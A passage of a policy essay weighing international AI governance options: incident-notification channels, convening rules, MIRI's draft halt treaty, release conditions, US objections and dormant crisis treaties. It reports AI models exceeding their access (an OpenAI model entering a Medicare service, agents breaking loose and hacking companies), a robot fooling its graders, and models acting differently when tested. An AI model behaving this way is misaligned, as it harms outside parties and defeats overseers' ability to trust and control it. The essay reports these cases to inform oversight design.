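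Even so, the channel is the best evidence that governments will accept notification before they accept an automatic pause. When Trump agreed to it in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he again opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A government with that view would be unlikely to sign an automatic pause, yet it has agreed to warn its main rival about accidents. It has not yet publicly agreed to any rule specific enough for others to tell whether it has been broken.

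### What a convening rule has to settle

A duty to notify and meet needs almost as much drafting as a duty to stop. The table compares what is publicly known about the American–Chinese channel with a hypothetical rule for the five states that were to share a test of automated AI research.

| Question | The US–China channel | An invented rule |
|---|---|---|
| What must a government report? | Serious incidents involving its models, with no public definition | Any unauthorised entry by an AI agent into an outside system, any copy of a model outside its developer's control, and any score above 30 per cent on the research test |
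| How fast? | Swiftly, with no public deadline | Within 24 hours of the company's discovery. Technical staff talk within 48 hours and ministers meet within seven days |
| Who may call the meeting? | Not public | The reporting state, any state the incident has touched, or the joint testing team |
| What must it share? | Not public | What the system did, whether it is still running, where copies may be, and what stopped it |
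| What if nobody agrees? | Not public | The testing team publishes its findings, each government states in writing within 14 days what it will do, and ministers meet again after 30 |
| What if a government stays silent? | Not public | The joint team may inspect the company |

An incident from June 2026 shows why the first row matters. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. A government that preferred to keep quiet could argue that the incident was not serious, since nobody was hurt and national security was not at stake. The invented rule would require a report because the model got in, whatever it found. A rule that describes the event leaves less to argue about than one that relies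 on the word "serious", but it will also produce many reports of incidents that turn out to be trivial.

The same case shows why the deadline should run from the company's discovery. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. A direct line between two governments is no use while only the company knows, so each state needs a domestic law that makes companies report to it first. The 24-hour limit in the table copies the one that governments already accept for reporting certain disease outbreaks.

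Deciding who can call a meeting is harder. If only the state where a company is based can call one, that state can hide an embarrassing result. If any state can, China and the United States could summon each other over every new model and demand technical details. The invented rule lets a state call a meeting only after an event on its own territory or a finding by the joint team. The Council of Europe's AI convention will let a majority of its parties convene their conference, but a state that needs to act quickly might not have time to assemble a majority.

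Governments will also want to protect what they share. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even that. The four facts in the table would let another government look for stray copies or defend its own networks, but not check whether its own models have the same fault. For that, its engineers might need to know how the failing model was trained or which software flaw it used, and a rival could exploit those details.

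Notice alone would help governments avoid misunderstandings, even if they never agreed on any limit to AI development. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could misread a technical event as an attack. For example, if an American company's AI agent strayed into a Chinese power company's network, the intrusion would look like an American cyberattack until somebody explained it.

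If the ministers meet and disagree, nothing changes, because there is no default. The invented rule adds some pressure, because each government has to put its name to a decision that the public can compare with the testers' findings. Negotiators could go further and bar the company from using the model until the ministers agree, but that would be an automatic trigger, which the states that signed up for a meeting would probably reject.

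### Meetings in place of action

The main objection is that governments may meet and do nothing else. In the example of the model that scored 62 and then 64 per cent in August, the automatic version of the agreement stopped large training runs in five countries three days after the panel's vote. Under the convening version, ministers would meet within a week. If two wanted a pause and three wanted more tests, they might agree to talk again in a month while the company started training its next model. All five governments would have kept their promise, and each could tell its voters that it was dealing with the problem. If AI is already speeding up AI research, a month's delay is more dangerous because models can improve more in that time.

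Governments also cannot count on the other side to answer a hotline. The United States and China agreed on a direct secure telephone link in 1997 and have had a military hotline since 2008. The military line allows 48 hours for a response, and American officials have complained that sometimes nobody picks up, according to the Dominican Republic Post. After the United States shot down a suspected Chinese surveillance balloon in 2023, China declined Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's request for a call with his Chinese counterpart. A line that one side ignores during a political crisis could well fail in an AI crisis too, since the two are likely to happen at the same time.

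Supporters of contact reply that a crisis is a bad time to start talking. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for Washington and Beijing to develop a habit of talking beforehand. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported that Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, saw the September summit's emphasis on working-level contact and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable. Yuyuan Tantian gives the more technical reason that without notifications there is no record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop. A few years of reports on minor incidents would also give negotiators data for a later automatic trigger, including how often alarms are false.

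The balloon episode fits this reply. Austin asked for a ministerial call during a public quarrel, when even answering was a political concession. Engineers who exchange reports every month concede much less by sending the next one. Running the AI dialogue through the trade talks may also help, because trade negotiators meet regularly, but a tariff dispute could then interrupt the warnings.

Still, habit can't make a government stop a profitable training run, and both sides may come to expect nothing more from a channel that only ever carries minor news. States could guard against this by writing the next step into the first agreement, as the stepped version of the five-state agreement does by requiring notification at 30 per cent and a pause at 60. A reluctant government might accept a weaker form that fixes the notification duty now and sets a date, perhaps two years away, by which the parties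 must vote on adding the pause. Each party would then vote knowing how honestly the others had reported.

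## The case for halting before any warning sign appears

Supporters of an immediate halt doubt that a vote in two years' time on adding a pause would come soon enough, or that a threshold would start a response early enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has developed this position in the most detail. Its researchers wrote in *The Problem* (2024) that they could not comfortably rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and that building it this decade would lead to an unprecedented catastrophe. In September, Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) called on governments to prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

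### Why a threshold may come too late

A trigger that relies on capability evaluations can fire only after a company has built the dangerous model, because the evaluations need a model to test. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that this makes governments' task much harder. Before such a model exists, governments need to control only training, which takes thousands of specialised chips. Afterwards they must also control how people run the model. If it is good at AI research, its owners can use it to find algorithms that need fewer chips. Karnofsky's buffer helps only if developers know roughly how near the capability is, and Scher and colleagues say nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training.

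Triggers also take time to work. Even with the monthly tests of the invented five-state agreement, a company could pass 60 per cent the day after a test and continue for about seven weeks before the pause took effect. Scher and colleagues think that AI able to do AI research by itself might produce far more capable systems within months or a few years, so seven weeks could be a large part of the time available. Progress can also jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress at once.

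Decisive evidence of danger may never appear, because the hardest problems of alignment (getting AI to pursue the aims its developers intend) may show up only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. If so, people can safely test only weaker systems, and a passed test is little evidence that the next system will be safe.

In the earlier example, the government that put the chance of the dangerous capability at 60 per cent expected to gain 539 from a trigger that always worked. It expects to gain less from an immediate halt, 500, because the halt incurs the slowdown's cost of 100 even if the capability never appears. But if the trigger has more than about a 7 per cent chance of firing too late, the halt becomes the better choice. A longer halt that cost 300 would be better only if the trigger had at least a 44 per cent chance of firing too late. The government that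 put the chance of the capability at 2 per cent expects to lose 80 from the shorter halt and 280 from the longer one, however unreliable the trigger is. The argument about lateness can therefore persuade only governments that are already worried.

### The signs that have already passed

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a 2025 blog post, argues instead from what AI has already done. It considers a hypothetical if-then commitment written in 2020, in which developers promised to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, broke out of containment in a toy example, or displayed some ability to pursue a goal by taking actions itself. AI has since done, or nearly done, all of these things. The post concludes that companies should act as if they had made the promise, and pause until safety researchers agree on the right protections and companies have put them in place.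 On this view, a pause is due when a system looks potentially dangerous, even if AI has not met every condition exactly.

Probably no one in 2020 would have written those conditions, because AI had already met at least two of them. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II, a strategy game that takes thousands of decisions to win, which surely requires some degree of agency. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described a simulated robot hand that learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that the people grading it thought it had grasped the object. That looks like deception, even if the system was not aware that it was misleading anyone. A promise in those words would have stopped AI development on the day companies signed it. To get companies to sign, the drafters would have had to narrow the conditions, perhaps to deception that persisted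 after developers tried to train it away. It is less clear that the models of 2025 met a condition like that.

Written commitments are better evidence. Karnofsky's six tripwires of 2024 include state hacking and automated AI research. That September, he wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that even the most powerful models were not yet capable enough to pose catastrophic risks. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) says that eighteen months later Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that could hack at the level of a nation state. Companies also report that AI has begun to automate AI research.

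So models have plausibly reached at least two of the six, and no government has halted development. But an if-then commitment calls for a halt only if the protections are missing. Anthropic followed Mythos with Project Glasswing to try to prevent a cybersecurity crisis. If those protections were good enough, this is how an if-then commitment should work, but no international body had the authority to decide whether they were.

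Yudkowsky and colleagues, who campaign for a halt, also list the incidents of summer 2026. AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, and in July they were hacking other companies. OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July, and in August it emerged that events had been much worse than its first account implied. The incidents weaken one argument for a halt, since signs of danger were visible before any catastrophe, but they strengthen another, because the public learned of the May incidents more than two months late and governments let development continue. Still, people who get used to each new sign could guard against this by writing down in advance how they will respond to the next one. The record of ignored signs therefore supports binding triggers at least as well as it supports an immediate halt.

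### The draft agreement

Even a halt needs a line that developers may not cross. *AI breakout time*, a blog post written before the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, lists options for this line such as freezing each company at its present level, letting the others catch up with the leader, or capping the number of chips that anyone may hold. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, would prefer to limit capabilities, but their draft treaty limits computation and chips because nobody can measure capabilities before training.

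| Activity | Limit in the draft | What that means |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10²⁴ operations | About three times the computation that GPT-3 took. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, would be over the limit |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Banned above 10²³ operations | People can go on using existing models but can't change them much |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing, and the developer may use only listed methods |
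| Training below 10²² operations | Unrestricted | About a week's work for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips |
| Owning chips | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s only in declared, monitored facilities | About $500,000 of hardware at 2025 prices. Owners have 120 days to comply |

The chip limit supports the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at a realistic speed would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be too slow to be much use for breaking the ban. The draft also prohibits research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or more efficient to train, because better algorithms would weaken every limit in the table. To enforce this, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal, and some could get permission to exceed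 the training limits.

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement and oversee a technical body. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. The body could pause an approved training run if it saw "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", which the draft does not define. Its head could also tighten the thresholds immediately for 30 days. The halt therefore has its own triggers, which are hard to define in some of the same ways.

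Any member could request an inspection of a suspected secret site, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But the Council decides by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. They would depend mostly on their own intelligence services and on whistleblowers to catch each other cheating at undeclared sites.

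Members would deny AI chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement, and could impose sanctions on any country that tried to build superintelligence. As a last resort, they could sabotage, seize or bomb that country's AI hardware, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. It would still face attack if it then pursued superintelligence.

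Scher and colleagues say many of their numbers should be treated "only as guesses", but they don't list which ones. They say nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, so they set the ban's threshold slightly below the near-frontier models of August 2025. They also say the limit of 16 chips may have to drop to eight.

The design also assumes that monitoring how people use existing models would be fairly easy, because in August 2025 the drafters judged that the models available then did not obviously help much with building superintelligence. If companies are right that automated research has begun, a halt signed today would have to restrict how people use current models as well as how they train new ones, which the drafters say would require more invasive measures. That would support their claim that waiting makes a halt harder, but it would also mean that their draft,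 as written, might no longer stop progress.

### What would allow work to resume

A trigger lets development continue until someone shows that it is dangerous, whereas a halt stops development until someone shows that it is safe. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for lifting the halt they propose, including an alignment field that has been solving problems for years, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored development project. They think meeting such conditions might take decades.

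Finke (2026) studies such release conditions in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Finke reviews earlier agreements on weapons and the environment, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and finds that none sets out criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit clauses mainly cover a state that wants to leave early. Finke then grades seven kinds of condition on four criteria. A condition is accurate if it tracks whether the danger has fallen, even when people try to manipulate it, and verifiable if everyone can tell when it has been met. The other two criteria are how much freedom the condition leaves each state and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully.

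| Release condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the limits stay unless all agree to end them) | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
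| Progress in safety research and social preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a new body specifies later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

No condition is both highly accurate and easy to verify. A date is easy to check but doesn't measure danger. Progress in preparedness is a good indicator of danger, but governments would argue over whether researchers had made enough. Compute thresholds involve the same trade-off.

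Both supporters and opponents of a halt could also game the conditions for ending it. Companies that want to resume would try to meet the wording of a condition, whether or not they fulfilled its purpose. Anyone who wants the halt to continue could try to stop a condition from being met, and Finke notes that they could deliberately cause incidents if the condition were an absence of incidents. If the limits ended on a fixed date, developers could spend the final months preparing to expand immediately afterwards. Governments could instead appoint a council of experts to decide, but the governments and the council might disagree about which risks matter or how much risk is acceptable.

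Proving safety by testing is particularly hard. In an experiment Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A condition based on the first round would have let the model through. Even if a model completes 3,000 independent trials without a dangerous failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. A model that does a million tasks a day could still fail hundreds of times daily. This estimate also assumes that the model behaves the same way outside the test.

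Finke recommends that the limits last five years, during which a new organisation would propose release conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions by the end of that period, they could extend the limits by two years or end the agreement. Any state could leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is roughly the fastest anyone has expanded a frontier data centre.

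This would be easier to sign than a halt of unlimited length, but it would lose some of the halt's benefit. A government that wanted to resume could reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension, and the limits would end after five years without anyone having shown that resuming was safe. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely by withholding its consent. Each government would have to decide whether it feared a veto on extending the limits more than a veto on lifting them.

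There is also disagreement about how best to use the time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that restraint matters because safety research takes time, and that AI systems could speed it up a great deal. A halt at the level set in the MIRI draft would rule out training AI systems that are better at this research. Scher and colleagues accept that loss, arguing that early systems may be unable to solve the problem and that systems capable enough to solve it may be too dangerous to trust. If the essay is right, the best point to halt is somewhat later, which brings back the problem of recognising that point before it has passed.

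### The price, the politics and the countries outside

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI capabilities and America's technological lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, expose sensitive information to inspectors, and create powers that governments could abuse. People could keep using existing models, so the largest loss would be the benefits that better models might have brought, for example to medicine, and over decades that loss could be enormous.

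PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* concedes that pausing too early could mean missing out on benefits. Its answer is a rule it attributes to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that when a deadline is uncertain, one should do whatever would be best if the shortest deadline were correct. This works well when acting early means giving up little, as when leaving early for a train, but badly when it means giving up a lot and the short deadline is unlikely. In the earlier example, the government that puts the danger at 2 per cent would have to give up 100 for a benefit worth 20 if it followed the rule. MIRI's position depends on the judgement that the danger is much more likely than that, and so large that almost no economic benefit could outweigh it.

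Governments that reject this judgement will not sign, and the drafters admit that there is no political will for their agreement. They therefore outline stages for reaching it. The first two include joint declarations, chip tracking, secure communication channels and advance notice of very large training runs. A ban on training comes only later. Supporters of convening triggers want much the same first steps. A government could take these steps without accepting that a halt should follow, so calling for a halt need not prevent a smaller agreement, unless governments refuse the first steps for fear that they will lead to a halt.

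A halt that only some countries join could also move AI development elsewhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, Chinese companies would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. In a separate post, MIRI accepts that researchers might emigrate, and that companies outside the agreement could undercut those inside, which would then lobby their governments to leave. Its proposed remedy is mainly to control the supply of chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. If the countries that control these steps joined, outsiders would struggle to replace their chips as they wore out. Members would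 also share computing power for approved uses, ban imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement, and threaten to arrest researchers who moved abroad to continue prohibited work.

These measures could hold back a small country for years. They would work less well against a major power that left the agreement with its own chip industry, and a strike on an American or Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. MIRI wants at least as much adherence as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined that treaty, North Korea left it, and all four have nuclear weapons. The world has so far survived those exceptions, whereas MIRI believes that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. If MIRI is right about the danger, a halt would have to work better than the nuclear treaty has, for as long as the alignment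 problem remained unsolved.

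## The case against relying on advance agreements

An immediate halt, an automatic slowdown and a duty to meet all require governments to make promises before a disaster happens. The Trump administration and its allies object to most such promises because they expect limits on AI development to do more harm than good. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) have a different concern. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, they argue that an AI crisis is plausible but that governments will probably bind themselves only after one.

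### The objections from Washington

Trump's main objection is that the United States could lose its lead over China. The day after Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Trump told journalists that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He thought that winning would also help to address the risks.

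Trump's argument is about C in the earlier example, the loss from slowing down. If a country that slows down loses a contest that decides everything else, C may be larger than B, the harm prevented. The agreement would then be a bad deal no matter how likely the danger is.

But slowing down would be that harmful only if China kept going. So the objection is strong against slowing down alone and weaker against a trigger that binds both countries, provided the United States could catch China cheating. Xi has sounded more open to limits than Trump. At their September summit, Xi spoke of keeping AI "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026). But China gave up nothing by saying so. Wilkinson and colleagues think Beijing can't accept giving outsiders access to confidential model weights and training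 processes. Without some such access, Washington would have little reason to trust a Chinese pause.

Critics also question whether the administration believes its own argument. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council. In December 2025 he defended overriding state AI laws, saying China would otherwise "race ahead". Lee (2025), in *Big Tech Always Gets Its Way With This White House*, replied that China was a "useful bogeyman" until American technology companies wanted to sell to it. The argument could be right even if the policy is inconsistent, but it is harder to see how winning would protect anyone from loss of control. A lead gives a country time to work on safety only if it is willing to use the time that way. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*,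 quote OpenAI's founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warning that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If so, it matters much less which country builds such a system first.

Sacks's main objection is that regulation would entrench the leading companies. He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that its requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but do not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. A compliance cost of $20 million a year, for example, would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but all the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. The same worry applies to Altman's proposal for an American-led international forum that would certify companies and countries.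 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the biggest labs already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through certification.

A compute threshold could exempt small developers, but Sacks argued in October that the exemption would not last. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his criticism of a draft bill that treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. He said Anthropic had written the bill. By the figures in MIRI's draft treaty, about 1,300 H100 chips, worth some $40 million, could do that much training in three months. More start-ups will pass the threshold as computation gets cheaper, so Sacks is probably right about a fixed one. Supporters of thresholds also want regular revisions, but they would lower the threshold as algorithms improve, whereas Sacks's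 argument implies raising it. Thresholds based on capability avoid some of this conflict, but they require tests that someone has to fund.

VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially ones that anybody can download and modify. If the advocates are right, exempting small developers would leave out part of the danger. Noah (2026) offers a better answer to the charge of capture in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*. He thinks regulation is necessary but would not leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. If those companies would benefit from writing the rules, somebody else should write them. The invented five-state agreement partly addresses this by having people outside the companies do the testing and make the finding.

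Sacks would rely on the companies and the courts instead. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told the two companies to slow down, since they are the frontier and could "agree not to build it". He refused to support suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", or an approval process that would take precedence over product liability. But an agreement between rivals not to build something might need an antitrust waiver. Without one, each company may have to slow down alone and hope that the others follow.

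Product liability gives a company a reason to be careful by making it pay for harm that its product causes. It works best when a court can trace the harm and the company can afford the damages. A catastrophe could cost far more than any AI company is worth, and the payment would come too late to prevent it. Constantin notes that from 9 December 2026 the European Union will apply strict liability, which doesn't require proof of negligence, to standalone software. The EU also has the AI Act, with its compute threshold, so a government can use liability alongside other rules.

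Trump and Sacks also doubt the danger is real. Trump said that "negative forces" were bringing up "things that won't happen". The Irish Times' *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence are part of 'sick conspiracy'* (2026) reported that he considers himself the only guardrail AI needs. Sacks said "I think this is becoming a panic" in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. The summer's incidents, in which AI agents attacked targets that nobody had given them, suggest that the warnings aren't invented, though none came close to a catastrophe. Doubt alone isn't a good reason to refuse a trigger, since even the government that put the chance of danger at 2 per cent expected to gain from one if false alarms were rare. A government that sceptical should bargain for a demanding threshold and repeated tests.

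Trump's remark about being the guardrail contains a more serious argument, that a government can intervene when it sees a need without committing itself beforehand. His administration accepts some oversight on those terms. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes an executive order that set up voluntary evaluations of frontier models and early access to them, and in September the leading labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that the United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them whenever it chooses, so it has no incentive to restrain them through international agreements. But it cannot regulate Chinese companies in the same way, and a president who wanted them to stop would have to persuade Beijing, probably during an emergency.

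### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think binding agreement is now close to impossible, and rivalry between the United States and China is only one of the reasons. Most other countries depend on American or Chinese technology, and care more about getting access to it than about strict rules. The UN works by consensus, which tends to reduce a text to what its least willing member will accept. Governments also have far less money and expertise than AI companies. Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million over two years, which is less than the major labs spend in a week. Governments disagree about basic facts too, partly because trust in scientists and the media has fallen, and partly because the companies run most of the tests. The paper concludes that better summits and clearer principles will not solve these problems.

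Since the paper came out in March 2026, the United States and China have agreed on a channel for AI incidents without waiting for a catastrophe. But the agreement is a small step with no public rules, and it followed a summer of alarming incidents, so it is about as much evidence for the paper's argument as against it.

A crisis can change what governments will accept because it makes the harm of doing nothing visible, shortens the time for decisions and weakens those who would otherwise block them. The opportunity is brief because attention soon moves on. Wilkinson and colleagues' most successful example is the financial crisis of 2007–08. The collapse of the American market in risky home loans spread through the world's banks, and more than $2 trillion in asset value disappeared. Central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers to keep banks open. Governments then made the G20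 their main forum on the economy, created the Financial Stability Board from a weaker predecessor, and adopted Basel III, international rules on how much capital banks must hold.

One of the reforms made after the 2008 financial crisis is an automatic trigger, which applies without a minister having to decide each case. Regulators score the world's most important banks, and a bank whose score passes a threshold faces closer supervision, new planning requirements and a capital surcharge, which means it must hold more capital to absorb losses. So governments can accept automatic rules for very powerful companies, but they accepted this one only after a crash, and it makes a bank safer without stopping its business. The reforms also disadvantaged poorer countries, which suffered from the crisis but had little say in the new rules.

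Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks after the WannaCry attack of May 2017, but little changed internationally because no institution had the jurisdiction or a prepared procedure. WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks a computer's files and demands payment to release them. Within a day it had infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries. It hit over a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals and cost the health service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix for the underlying flaw two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. An independent researcher stopped the spread by buying an internet domain name.

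Wilkinson and colleagues also credit the WannaCry attack with helping states clarify that hospitals and other critical infrastructure are off limits in cyberspace. But they note that states had developed the relevant UN norms as early as 2015. This advance agreement did not prevent the attack, which at most gave states a reason to take the norms more seriously.

The paper draws four conditions from its cases, which also include COVID-19 as an example of failure. The last column of the table below applies them to AI.

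| Condition for lasting reform | 2007–08 | WannaCry | A future AI crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can deny the problem | Banks failed and credit froze | Hospitals cancelled appointments | Likely if a power grid fails, less likely if a model escapes and does no visible damage |
| It hurts all major powers equally | All major economies suffered at once | It spread widely and at random | Uncertain, since one country's model may harm another country |
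| Experts already have authority | Central banks did | Britain's cyber security centre did, although it was new | AI safety institutes mostly advise. Sacks has questioned the independence of METR, a leading evaluator |
| Institutions for coordination exist | Finance ministries and the G20 took the lead | Britain had one, but no international body had jurisdiction | The institutes have a network, but no formal role in a crisis |

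The second condition may be the hardest for AI to meet. If an American company's model shut down Chinese power stations, China would suffer the damage and might suspect an attack, while the United States would have a diplomatic problem. That could make both governments less willing to cooperate. A crisis like the failure of AI systems used by banks everywhere would help governance most, but supporters of a halt are worried about a different danger.

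### Treaties kept ready

Governments can draft agreements now and leave them unsigned until a crisis makes signing possible. Wilkinson and colleagues call this approach an "off-the-shelf" or "dormant" strategy. States would first settle the core of a text, including the main obligations, the wording, how to carry it out and, in general terms, how to enforce it. The rest would be separate modules, which governments could choose to suit the crisis and amend later. Existing bodies would monitor and enforce the agreement as far as possible. The Financial Stability Board, for example, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI without a new treaty.

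Their example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016. It added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. HFCs, which had replaced the chemicals the protocol banned, do little harm to ozone but warm the climate strongly. Wilkinson and colleagues say an American-led draft for phasing them down was ready years before enough governments supported it. Countries had also tried out positions in informal talks alongside the official negotiations. When the politics changed, they had a text to work from and could agree faster.

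The refrigerant amendment supports drafting early, but no sudden disaster prompted it, so it does not show that governments need a crisis to act. It also built on a successful treaty with regular meetings and established procedures, which an AI agreement would lack. An AI draft would also become outdated much faster than one about refrigerants. A compute threshold that looked sensible in 2026 might be useless in 2029, so negotiators would have to keep updating a text that nobody had signed.

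In the five-state example, the signed trigger automatically stopped large training runs after the August tests. If the agreement had been only a draft, nothing would have happened in August. Suppose that in November the model's agents disabled hospitals in all five countries. Ministers could adopt the draft within weeks instead of spending years negotiating one, but the hospitals would already have been disabled. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that using such a draft would still depend on "political will in the moment".

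To prepare the text, states would also have to agree on its obligations and broadly on enforcement, which is much of what the paper says they can't do now. Wilkinson and colleagues answer that agreeing on a draft is easier than signing one, because a government commits no money and can postpone the hardest questions about enforcement and sovereignty. That is plausible for officials working quietly on a text that may never come into force, but governments will bargain harder over the draft as a crisis looks more likely.

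### Crises that leave no second chance

This approach needs a first disaster that governments can survive and learn from. They could probably still act after a market crash or the misuse of an autonomous weapon, but they might not be able to if people lost control of a highly capable AI system. Wilkinson and colleagues list loss of control among their possible crises but don't explain how a treaty could follow if people never regained control.

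How much this matters depends on how likely an advance agreement is. Suppose governments have a 10 per cent chance of signing a trigger beforehand, and a 60 per cent chance of adopting a prepared text after a crisis if they survive it and can still act. Preparing for the crisis then offers better odds of an agreement unless more than five in six first crises leave governments unable to act. If the chance of signing beforehand is 30 per cent, that threshold falls to one in two. These numbers are invented, and the comparison covers only the odds of an agreement, not the harm the first crisis does to people. It also treats the two approaches as alternatives, although governments can try to sign a text now and keep it ready if they fail.

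Wilkinson and colleagues do recommend several kinds of advance commitment. They want the dormant treaties to include pre-agreed red lines that activate a set procedure when crossed, such as reporting a threat when someone uses AI to design a biological weapon. They want companies to coordinate shutdowns and software fixes according to agreed red lines. They also advise each government to create emergency powers that are "automatically activated" under conditions specified in advance. These powers would let officials demand data, impose temporary restrictions on AI systems and open international channels, subject to courts and transparency rules.

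These emergency powers are automatic triggers, although they are domestic and respond to a crisis rather than an early warning sign. A government could make them respond earlier by lowering the threshold. If all five states in the invented agreement passed the same law, with the same test and a pause at 60 per cent, they would have most of the agreement's terms without a treaty. But any of them could repeal its law in the week a model reached 60 per cent, without owing the others an explanation.

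## Can warning signs be detected before serious harm?

A threshold of 60 per cent, whether in a treaty or a national law, can protect people only if someone measures the model in time and tells those who can act. Proposals for triggers rely on four main kinds of indicator, and AI companies hold most of the data for all four.

| Indicator | Who holds the data | How early | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
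| Tests of dangerous capabilities | The developer, and any outside testers it lets in | After training, but before release | New models outgrow the tests, and a score is not a measure of danger |
| Speed of AI-assisted AI research | The developer | Perhaps months before AI can do the research alone | Estimates are imprecise, and the best models may be secret |
| Incidents and near misses | The developer, and sometimes the victim | After something has gone wrong, ideally before serious harm | Nobody may notice them, and reporting rules may leave them out |
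| Changes in human oversight | The developer | Possibly before any incident | People may approve work that they have no time to check |

### Tests that models outgrow

Capability tests give the earliest direct evidence of a dangerous ability, because a developer can run them before anyone outside the company uses the model. But they become less informative as models improve. If a model completes 190 of 200 tasks, its successor can gain only ten more, however much better it is. METR, a non-profit in California that evaluates frontier models, has found this happening with Anthropic's benchmarks. Its researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Testers can write harder tasks, but that takes time. A model may also behave differently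 when it recognises a test.

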